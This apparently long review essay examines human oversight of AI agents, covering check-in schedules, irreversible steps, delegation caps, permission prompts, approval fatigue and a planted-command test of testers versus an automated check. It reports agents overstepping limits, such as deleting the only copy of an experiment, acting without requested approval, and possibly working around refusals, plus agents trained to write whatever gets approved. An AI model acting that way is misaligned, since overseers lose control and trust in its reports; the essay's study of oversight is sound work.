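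Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, in which the model made an error on about 5% of steps. They counted each check as equal to the work of 1, 4 or 16 steps, and in each case the formula correctly predicted which of the intervals they tried would require the least total work. A program did the checking without mistakes, so the result supports the mathematics but doesn't show how well a person would do.

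### Errors that don't behave like the model's

The model assumes that an error spoils everything after it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Errors therefore carry forward, but less completely than the model assumes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found signs that mistakes led to further mistakes in an estimated 20% to 48% of agent failures on three benchmarks, although judging which steps were wrong was partly subjective.

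Overall, agents in the study by Rahman and colleagues solved the task in only about 30% of the runs where they made a mistake. Software agents recovered in 72% of such runs, because a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem, while computer-use agents recovered in 19%. An owner can therefore probably leave an agent alone for longer when automatic tests cover the work. In the shop, no test would fail if the agent merged a married couple's records, since the database would accept the merged record.

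In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no first mistake to find, so the user in Zhou's model could inspect every step and still not know which step to return the agent to.

A quick look at the end may also miss the failure. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Checking only at the end is much safer if the person compares the whole result with the original request, which takes longer than reading the agent's last message.

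### When the reviewer can't tell

In the experiment, each error had a clear right answer. The shopping list showed what should be in the cart, and the participant could compare it with a screenshot. The shop's duplicates are harder to check, because an owner who confirms "remove duplicates" at an extra checkpoint still hasn't seen the rule about shared addresses. The model determines when the user looks, on the assumption that the user will see what matters.

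It also assumes that the user recognizes every error. Suppose an agent does ten steps, each 90% accurate, and a reviewer checks every step but misses 30% of the errors. By Zhao and colleagues' formula for imperfect checks, about 3% of the steps the reviewer accepts are wrong, so about 28% of runs contain an error that the reviewer approved. Without any checks, 65% of runs would contain an error. A second check with the same miss rate would reduce the 28% to about 9%, but only if its misses were independent of the first one's, which they probably aren't when a tired person reads the same log twice.

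A missed error also makes the next diagnosis harder. The user starts from the last confirmed step, but if they confirmed it by mistake, the first error is further back, among steps they don't inspect.

How often real reviewers miss errors depends on the task and how carefully they read. The annotators in the study by Rahman and colleagues read whole runs with a purpose-built tool and agreed well, but not perfectly, on where the first mistake was. Six AI models did much worse at the same job. The best found the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs, so replacing the person with a general-purpose model doesn't make the assumption true. Newer models may do better.

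### What a minute of checking costs

Zhou's model measures only time, and gives a minute of the owner's attention the same weight as a minute of the agent's work. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily and found that the minutes between checks cause problems too. Ten often watched the agent while they waited, which felt like a waste of time. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, but then lost track of what the agent was doing or stayed away longer than they had intended.

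For these users, five checks at four-minute intervals could be much worse than one check after 20 minutes, even if the confirmations take the same total time, because frequent checks keep the person from doing something else in between. This favors fewer checks than the model implies, or several in a row at the start, while the person is still thinking about the task and an error would spoil the most work.

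Waiting for the person can also delay the agent, and people increasingly run several agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate penalties to delaying a task, interrupting the person and taking up the person's time with answering. Agents in the model can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and the paper shows that an agent with plenty of such work can be better off asking early. It also shows that an agent can't choose well by looking only at its own task, since its question may hold up a more urgent one from another agent. A check-in schedule that suits one agent may therefore be too demanding for a person running five.

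The shop's agent could use this by asking about shared addresses early and setting up the new database while it waits. The check-in would barely delay the job, but the owner would still have to stop and think.

### Steps that cannot be undone

The last assumption is that the agent can redo any step. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own context, which a system can always roll back, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. For example, rolling back the agent's context does not retract an email it sent to customers. Even when a rollback is possible, the software may not offer one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

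Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three-quarters of them irreversible. In one run that counted as a success, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, which neither diagnosis nor correction could have recovered.

Irreversible steps change when an agent should check in. In the two-step example, suppose the first step prepares the customer list and the second sends the announcement. At 90% accuracy, a check between them adds 0.79 minutes on average. Without it, the agent sends an average of 0.11 announcements per task to a faulty list. The check is therefore worthwhile if a faulty announcement does more harm than losing about seven minutes.

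At 99% accuracy, this break-even point rises to about 97 minutes, and at 99.9% to nearly 17 hours. So it can make sense to drop the check before a moderately harmful step when the agent is more accurate. But if people trust the agent with bigger jobs as it improves, the harm from each error may grow as fast as errors become rarer, which would leave the check as valuable as before.

Some steps could do harm that no amount of saved time would make up for. The formula can represent such a step with an infinite redo time. Any stretch that combines the step with earlier unconfirmed work then has an infinite expected redo time, so the agent has to stop for a check immediately before the step, however long the check takes and however small the chance of an error. Zhou and colleagues leave such mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions to future work.

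Even this isn't enough, because the irreversible step can go wrong. The agent should therefore do as much as possible in a form it can still change, such as a finished draft with its list of recipients, and leave only the release for last. *Cordon* (2026) builds this into software that can roll back local changes and holds external effects, such as messages and network requests, until a decision to commit them. For this to work, the rules and classifiers that sort an agent's actions must identify which ones are irreversible.

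The check before sending also has to cover any earlier work the owner hasn't confirmed. For the shop's announcement, the request should include the rule about shared addresses and the names of some of the customers the agent removed.

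## What delegation theory says about setting limits instead of approving each step

Every check-in described so far requires the owner to look at something, such as a question, a stage of the work or a draft email. The owner could instead set limits before the work starts and let the agent decide everything within them. Economists call this delegation and have studied it since the 1970s. In their models, a principal lets an agent, usually an employee or adviser, make a decision whose results the principal bears. The agent knows more about the case than the principal but wants something slightly different.

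The economist Bengt Holmström set out the delegation problem in 1977 and returned to it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. The principal can't pay the agent for good decisions, so it can only limit which decisions the agent may make. The agent then picks the permitted decision it likes best.

### One refund, four arrangements

Suppose the shop's agent also handles complaints and has to decide what share of each order to refund. The right share is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and it depends on details that the agent has read and the owner hasn't. The agent always wants to refund 0.1 more than the owner would. The owner's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error makes the loss four times as large. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, note that much of the research on delegation uses this setup.

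If the owner decides alone, without reading the complaints, the best policy is to refund half of every order. The average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, which corresponds to a typical error of about 29 percentage points.

The owner could instead ask the agent for the right figure and then decide. But if the owner believed the agent, the agent would add 0.1 to every figure. An owner who knew this would subtract 0.1, which would give the agent a reason to add 0.2. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that this kind of adviser reveals only which of several ranges the right figure falls into.

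With a bias of 0.1, the agent can use at most two ranges: "small" for cases below 0.3 and "large" for the rest. The owner refunds the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary has to be at 0.3 because in a case at that point the agent wants to refund 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Each range has to be 0.4 wider than the one below it, so three ranges wouldn't fit between 0 and 1. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12, or about 0.031.

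If the owner lets the agent decide freely, every refund is 0.1 too high and the loss is 0.1², or 0.010.

The last arrangement is to let the agent decide up to a cap, c. If the right refund is below c − 0.1, the agent refunds what it wants and the loss is 0.01. In all other cases it refunds c. The average loss is:

L(c) = 0.01 × (c − 0.1) + [0.1³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

As the cap c rises, this loss changes at the rate 0.01 − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 0.9. The best cap is therefore 0.9, with a loss of about 0.0087. This cap changes the agent's choice only when the right refund is above 0.8. Those right refunds average 0.9, so an owner who knew only that the agent had reached the cap would also choose 0.9. Ball and Gao give the same condition for the best cap in a more general model.

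The table shows how the four arrangements compare as the agent's bias grows.

| Agent's bias | Decide alone | Take advice | Delegate fully | Delegate with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, almost all of the benefit comes from using the agent's knowledge and little comes from the cap. At a bias of 0.3, full delegation is worse than deciding alone, but delegation with a cap of 0.7 is much better than either. Limits therefore matter most for agents that are useful but too biased to have complete freedom. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5 and the agent always refunds exactly that amount, so it has no freedom left.

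A cap can also be too strict. With a bias of 0.1, a cap of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.010, the same as having no cap, and a cap of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.015. An owner who tightens every limit to be safe may do worse than one who sets none, at least where no single error is disastrous.

These results don't depend entirely on the convenient numbers. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out the best permitted set under more general conditions. When the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, that set is an interval, so the agent may choose anything between two limits. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that delegation is better than advice unless the two parties' interests are far apart.

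### Why the principal has to keep the promise

Under full delegation, the owner can work out the right refund from the one the agent chooses. If the agent refunds 0.6, the right refund is 0.5, and the owner will be tempted to take back the extra 0.1. But an agent that expected this would refund 0.7 instead. The two would then be back to giving and taking advice, and the loss would rise from 0.010 to 0.031, so the owner has to leave the agent's decisions alone to benefit from its knowledge.

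Requiring approval can also distort what an agent tells the principal. Dessein found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who gives up the veto too, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent facing a veto can shape its proposals to get them approved, so the principal learns less from them.

Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, studied a principal who can't make a binding promise to accept an agent's decisions, but who deals with a series of agents and cares about future dealings. They found that when the agent's bias is small, the best arrangement is again to let the agent decide up to a threshold. An owner who uses an AI agent can keep that promise more easily, because the software can let every refund below the cap go through without prior review.

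### Formal and real authority

The owner in the refund example can't investigate complaints. Most owners can, but it takes time. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a principal who decides how much effort to put into investigating. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule the agent. But if the principal hasn't studied the options, the agent has real authority, because the principal will approve whatever the agent proposes rather than blindly pick an alternative that would probably be worse.

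So a sensible person may approve proposals without examining them, even before getting tired. Researchers have since measured how often people do this with AI agents.

In the model, E is the probability that the principal learns enough to judge the options, and e is the same probability for the agent. B is the value to the principal of the best option, and α is the share of B that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite. Leaving aside the effort of investigating, the principal expects:

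- E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B, when keeping formal authority
- e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B, when giving it to the agent

If E and e stay the same, the difference is E × e × (1 − α) × B. The right to decide is therefore valuable only when both parties know enough to have a preference and their preferences differ. Suppose the agent is informed 90% of the time and its favourite option is worth 80% as much as the best one. If the owner is informed 60% of the time, the right to decide is worth about 11% of B. If the owner still approves every proposal but is so overloaded with requests that they are informed only 10% of the time, it is worth less than 2% of B.

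Urgency has a similar effect. When a decision will soon be out of date, the principal investigates less before approving. If the agent's interests are close enough to the principal's, the principal doesn't investigate at all.

Aghion and Tirole argue that a human employee who expects to be overruled has little reason to investigate, so a boss who gives up authority, or is too busy to use it, encourages initiative. In their model, a firm does best when it is somewhat overloaded, because the overload makes the boss's promise not to interfere believable.

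According to delegation theory, a principal should delegate decisions that matter little to the principal, or on which the agent is trustworthy, and keep those the principal already understands well. When an agent cleans up a shop's customer database, the owner knows the customers and should probably decide which records refer to the same person. The agent probably knows more about database settings. A single line in the plan, "remove duplicates", contains one decision the owner should keep and several the owner should hand over, so the decisions can't be divided by the order of the steps or by how technical they look.

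Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement between approval and full delegation. The agent starts without permission, and the principal evaluates the work later and can stop it, though stopping causes some loss. The principal intervenes only when continuing would cause a larger loss. This arrangement suits loading records into a new database, but not sending the email to customers, which can't be undone.

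An uninformed principal can still use formal authority to rule out a seriously damaging option, provided the agent can prove that its proposal is a different one. The principal can refuse to approve anything without that proof. For example, an owner who can't read database code could refuse every deletion unless the agent shows a working backup. The owner still wouldn't know whether the deletion was wise, but would rule out the worst outcome.

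### Passing exceptions up the chain

People in the middle of a hierarchy can make some decisions, so those decisions need neither a limit nor approval from the top. Garicano (2000) explained in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* why organizations have layers even when everyone wants the same thing. It takes a lot of effort for everyone to learn everything, or to find out in advance who can solve a given problem. Workers at the bottom therefore learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists.

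Whether the agent should follow a standing instruction or ask the owner each time depends on how long the instruction takes to write, how long a question takes to answer, and how often the case comes up. Suppose the owner needs 30 minutes to write and test an instruction for one kind of duplicate, and 3 minutes to answer a question about a single case. The instruction saves time for any kind that comes up more than ten times. If the agent presents its questions clearly enough for the owner to answer in 30 seconds, the cut-off rises to sixty, and the agent should ask about more kinds of cases. Married couples who share an email address are common enough to justify an instruction either way. A customer who wants two separate accounts merged for tax reasons may come up only once, so the agent should ask.

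In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that early evidence from real organizations supports many of the theory's main predictions. The theory fits AI agents less well in one respect. A worker who can't solve a problem usually notices and passes it up. The shop's agent doesn't notice that the married couple is a problem, because its rule gives an answer.

#### A test with three tiers

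In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a hierarchy of this kind for medical questions. Language models play the roles of nurses, doctors and specialists in three tiers. Each model rates the risk of a case from low to critical, states its confidence, explains its reasoning and says whether to escalate. The case goes up a tier if any model in the current tier asks for escalation, or if the tier agrees on it after discussion. The tier above can accept the case or send it back with feedback. Another model then reads all the opinions and gives the final assessment.

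With Gemini-2.5 Pro in every role, the system chose the intended action in 62.0% of medical triage questions, which ask who should receive scarce care, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe medical answers, it responded appropriately 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the next-best method, but this gap is about as large as the uncertainty in the result.

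The tests of individual tiers are more useful for someone designing a chain of agents. Removing the lowest tier did the most damage and removing the highest did the least, though the comparison is a little unfair because the lowest tier had three models and the highest had one. Kim and colleagues also varied which models they put in each tier. With the strongest models in the lowest tier and the weakest at the top, the system was almost as safe as when it used the strongest models everywhere, and it was less safe with the order reversed.

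A chain of AI agents may need its best judgment at the bottom, unlike an ordinary company, where the most expensive experts sit at the top and see only the hard cases. A mistake that the first tier of agents doesn't flag may never reach anyone better. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they added models instructed to play down risks and avoid escalating. The system became less safe as the share of these models grew, though it held up better than two rival systems.

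The models also often requested human review when they were more than 90% confident, mostly because they rated the risk as high or critical. An agent that escalates only when it is unsure would not have escalated these cases. In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%. All of these tests involve judging written cases, so they don't show how well tiers would control agents that change files or send messages.

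#### Bias and limits in a chain

Longer chains of agents can add to the bias. Suppose a subagent recommends refunds that are 0.1 too high and the main agent adds another 0.1. Without a limit, the owner's loss rises from 0.010 to 0.040. With the cap of 0.9 that suited a single agent, the loss is 0.031, close to the 0.029 under the best cap. A limit on the final action still works reasonably well when the owner doesn't know how many agents handled the complaint.

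Dessein identifies cases in which the principal does best by delegating to an intermediary whose interests lie between the principal's and the agent's. An AI reviewer fits this description only if its judgment is closer to the owner's than the agent's is. A second copy of the agent's model may well have the same bias towards generous refunds and make the same mistake of treating two people with one email address as one customer.

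### How well AI agents fit the theory

Some of the economists' reasons for delegating depend on human psychology. An employee may stop looking for good ideas after the boss has rejected several. A software agent probably won't, unless it remembers the rejections and adjusts to them. Without this effect, the owner in Aghion and Tirole's model has no reason to give up the right to overrule, because the difference in the formula above is never negative. The simpler argument that limits save time still applies.

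The argument against taking advice also gets weaker. Advice was worse than delegation in the refund example because the agent exaggerated to get round the owner's correction. If an AI agent always overstates the right refund by 0.1 and doesn't react when the owner subtracts it, the owner can correct every figure perfectly and the loss is zero. Whether AI agents behave like this depends partly on their training. A developer who rewards an agent for getting its proposals approved may teach it to write whatever gets approved, which would bring back the exaggeration that made advice worse than delegation.

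An AI agent may also investigate too little, for example because its developer has limited how long it can run. Ball and Gao studied agents that have to make an effort to learn about a case. When the bias is small, the best permitted set has a cap and also a gap around the decision the agent would make if it knew nothing. In the refund example, an agent that hadn't read the complaint would refund 0.6 every time, so removing the options around 0.6 makes guessing less attractive. This would be a strange refund policy, but a similar rule makes sense for the duplicates. The owner could forbid the agent from merging two records only because they share an email address, so that it has to look for other evidence.

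#### When nobody knows the bias

Unlike the owner in the refund example, who knows that the agent is exactly 0.1 too generous, real owners don't know an AI agent's bias, which may also vary from task to task. Suppose the agent is unbiased on half of the complaints and 0.2 too generous on the other half, and the owner can't tell which are which. The best single cap is then about 0.86, a little stricter than the 0.9 that suits a constant bias of 0.1, because the large bias causes most of the harm. Being able to tell the complaints apart and give each kind its own cap would reduce the owner's loss only slightly, from 0.0154 to 0.0147.

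Tanner (2018) proved a more general version of this in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*. If large errors are sufficiently worse for the principal than small ones, the best policy is to give all agents the same cap, regardless of how many there are or what their possible biases are. Otherwise, the principal does better by offering different sets of limits and letting agents choose between them.

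In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) looked for limits that do as well as possible in the worst case. They found that when the decision is a single number, the best permitted set is always an interval with no gaps. Suppose the agent may refund up to 30% or exactly 100%. If it would like to refund 60%, it has to settle for one of the permitted amounts, and an owner who doesn't know how it ranks its second choices can't predict which it will pick. A gap is therefore risky with an unfamiliar agent, though it can be a useful way to make a familiar one investigate.

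In the basic model that Alonso and colleagues presented in 2025, the principal knows the agent's favourite action in every situation and is unsure only about how it ranks the alternatives. They found that this uncertainty can justify giving the agent more freedom, including the freedom to take actions that would never be best for the principal. Applying this result to AI agents requires some caution, because most owners know much less about their agents than the principal in the model does.

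A bigger difficulty is that bias in these models is a matter of degree. For example, a refund may be too high or too low, and a cap can correct it. But an agent that merges a married couple's customer records has misunderstood what a customer is, and limiting the number of merges would not address the owner's objection.

#### Writing limits that software can check

The owner has to write the permitted set in terms that software can check. "Refund at most 90% of the order" is easy to check, but "don't merge two different people" requires the same judgment that the agent got wrong. Aghion and Tirole assume that nobody can describe the possible projects in advance, so the principal in their model can only decide who has authority over them.

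In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider which parts of delegation theory carry over to AI. They keep authorized actions, reports and constraints, but drop the assumption that the agent has its own interests, which the principal can influence with incentives. Instead, they consider misalignment (goals or habits that differ from what the principal intended) and behavior that drifts over time. They also point out that human employees absorb an organization's plans and values through training and conversation, but an AI agent can't be relied on to do this, so the principal has to make them explicit beforehand.

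Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, so approving each reply would defeat its purpose, but a monthly review of overall patterns might come long after it had sent unpublished results to a journalist. They propose that the principal write an agenda of rules, values and conditions for escalation, let the agent work within it, inspect the results and then revise the agenda. They hold that the principal remains answerable for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because the principal had the opportunity to take precautions.

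They divide the possible failures into four kinds, which are easy to picture in the shop:

- Specification: the owner never says that spouses are separate customers.
- Translation: the owner does say so, but the software turns this into a rule about surnames.
- Compliance: the agent has the right rule and breaks it.
- Inspection: the log shows the mistake and the owner misses it.

This is a philosophical argument, and Baum and colleagues don't test whether agendas work better than approvals. Simpler limits are already in use. Companies have long told employees how much they may spend, which accounts they may use and which files they may open, and software can enforce all three on an AI agent. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe existing systems that restrict an agent's access to files, credentials and outside networks. They propose collecting such permissions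 in a "behavioral envelope", a written specification that also states where the agent must stop for a human. Separate software then checks the agent's interactions against the specification, so the limits hold even if the agent tries to exceed them. Their prototype demonstrates the main parts.

This answers part of the objection. An owner who can't define a wrong merge can still limit the damage from one by denying the agent permission to delete the old database or email customers. Such allow and deny rules work best when harm depends on something countable or on access to a particular system. They do little to prevent a harmful decision that uses only permitted tools and stays within every numerical limit.

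The owner must also decide what happens when the agent reaches a limit. In the refund example, the right refund lies between 0.8 and 1 when the agent reaches its limit. Paying 0.9 without asking gives an average loss of only 0.0033, so asking the owner is worthwhile only if the burden of asking is smaller than that. Deletions are different, because an agent that stops at its limit leaves the job half done. With a limit of 100 deletions, the agent should therefore ask the owner before going over it, and the software should count all 312 deletions before the first one runs. Otherwise the agent will have removed 100 customers by the time it asks, or it may split the job into four batches of 78 and never ask.

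## Approving actions one by one

An owner who can't express a limit in terms that software can check can still have the agent ask for approval before each action. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, and four worked this way at least some of the time. But people who answer many such requests approve nearly all of them, including most of the ones they should refuse.

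### What the person sees

The model inside an agent can't run anything by itself. It writes a tool call, and a program around it, called the harness, runs the call. A permission prompt is a pause between these two steps. The harness shows the call to the user and runs it only if the user approves. The result then goes back to the model, which writes the next call. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), one session can go through hundreds of these rounds.

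Products differ in which calls need approval. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, three ask before using a built-in tool to change a project file. Users can also be wrong about which approvals they have switched on. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to require approval, but it still created an email draft without asking. They concluded that asking for approval by default can create an appearance of control while the user's actual control shrinks.

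When a prompt does appear, it shows a command but not its effect, which the user has to work out. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a program. If the program uses a malicious outside package, the build can read the user's login key and change their command-line settings, yet the prompt looks the same as for a harmless build. The prompt for the shop's deletion would also leave the effect unclear, because it names only the list `dup_ids`. The researchers collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 105 of them the user's review was one of the causes.

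Refusing a command may not resolve much either, because a bare "no" covers only that command and the agent has to guess what the person objected to. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work. One had refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. This person couldn't tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal.

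### Why people stop reading

Salerno and colleagues then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that approving everything by hand defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

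Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands. Overall, 64% often approved at least one kind without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%.

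Knowing about the risks didn't make developers check more carefully either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without a close look, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and face more prompts. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may well be higher.

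Skimming requests can be reasonable. Suppose one request in 500 is dangerous and it takes 20 seconds to read a request properly. Catching the dangerous one takes 10,000 seconds of reading, or nearly three hours. That time is well spent if the command would wipe the customer database, but not if it would only break something the agent can fix in ten minutes. Someone who has just read 400 harmless requests has also not yet prevented any harm by reading them. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal, who approves proposals without investigating them, is in a similar position.

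Approval fatigue is only one reason people approve dangerous commands. A break would help with fatigue, but a well-rested person may still not understand the command, or may understand it but be in a hurry.

### The planted command

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, an automated check reviews the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of the user. To compare this check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it could do no harm.

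Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%) and did no worse in longer sessions.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
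| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six commands that the check missed. Letting either the testers or the check stop a command would have blocked 943, compared with 937 for the check alone.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose, and they probably wanted to finish the session and get paid. People may therefore guard their own work better than 13.6% suggests. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

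The fall from 17% to 5% needs some caution too, because each tester saw only one planted command. The figures therefore compare different testers rather than tracking one person as they tire. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may simply have clicked faster than the others. Fatigue is still the most natural explanation, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

The comparison with the automated check also covers only dangerous commands. A check that refused everything would score 100%, so a fair comparison of the two would include how often each refused harmless commands. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests to click "OK" won't make people safe,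 but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

A second comparison uses real work, where people did have something to lose. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

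### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If nearly all requests are safe, a careful person should approve nearly all of them too, so the high approval rate is weak evidence of reflexive clicking.

Two reviewers with the same approval rate can differ widely in how many dangerous requests they catch. Suppose 10 requests out of 1,000 are dangerous and both reviewers approve 97% of the total. One reads everything and refuses nine of the dangerous requests, plus 21 harmless ones that looked odd. The other refuses 30 requests at random and will probably catch none of the dangerous ones.

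We can infer little from the approval rate until we know how many of the requests were bad. If 100 of the 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only 30 must have approved at least 70 dangerous ones. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but that doesn't settle whether reviewers approve individual actions too readily, since a plan probably gives users more to disagree with.

Hospitals have the same difficulty with software that warns clinicians about a prescription or a missed test. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of the research, cautions against treating a dismissed alert as a sign of fatigue or inattention, because the alert may have been a duplicate or the clinician may have had a good reason to dismiss it.

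The planted command is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because everyone knows what the right answer was. Claude Code users' settings also show that many users find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 62% had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. But Salerno and colleagues warn against reading repeated approval as a preference, since a person may be approving out of habit or to meet a deadline. Software that learns from past approvals could therefore grant a standing permission based on a month of approvals the user gave while tired.

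### Trust, workload or habit

People may also become more lenient over months of working with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who regularly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects, using data from 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. These reviewers judged finished sets of changes instead of single commands, but they too faced a long series of similar requests.

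The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second half of each person's reviews. It rose from 27.9% to 42.4% between the earliest and latest tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical time between a submission and its review increased from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

The submissions weren't getting any smaller, which might have made them easier to approve. The reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general either, since approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

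- Trust: reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good, and sensibly approved more of it.
- Workload: reviewers had a growing backlog, so they took longer to reach a decision but eventually approved.
- Habituation: after many good experiences, reviewers inspected the code less and approved it by reflex.

The reviewers' comments suggest habituation. If reviewers had only come to trust the agents more, they would probably have approved more code but inspected it as closely as before. Instead, those whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely changed commented about as much as before. There is little support for the workload explanation, because reviews that took longer were hardly more likely to end in approval. The extra hours were probably spent waiting in the queue rather than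 reading.

This argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Reviewers often comment to point out problems, so better code would get fewer comments even from a careful reader. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. But they found that approval depended more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date, which is some evidence against the explanation that the agents improved. Checking a reliable source less closely is also reasonable, so trust and habit may be hard to separate even in principle.

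Medical research has much larger datasets. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed nearly 1.27 million reminders that software gave to 112 primary care clinicians. A reminder might say, for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. At that rate, two extra reminders per visit would cut acceptance by about half. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

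The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and Ancker and colleagues found no general decline in responses to six new reminders in the months after their introduction. The clinicians seem to have been reacting to too many uninformative reminders at once rather than growing numb to a familiar one. This was an observational study, and many of the dismissals were probably correct. But if permission prompts work similarly, removing repeats should help more than redesigning the prompt to look new, so the shop's agent shouldn't ask about the same kind of database query twenty times.

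### A reviewer with limited capacity

If people do get tired, asking them about more actions can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how with a simple model. An automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the guard escalates the rest to a human. The probability that the human catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

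r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Suppose a dangerous action is 30th in line, where the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching it. If the guard also escalates 20 harmless actions before it, the dangerous action becomes the 50th and the chance drops to 50%. Escalating fewer actions avoids this, but some dangerous actions then run unreviewed. The best threshold balances these two kinds of error.

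Turan ran the model on 125 actions a coding agent might take. In the table, a dangerous action is one that should have required at least human approval.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
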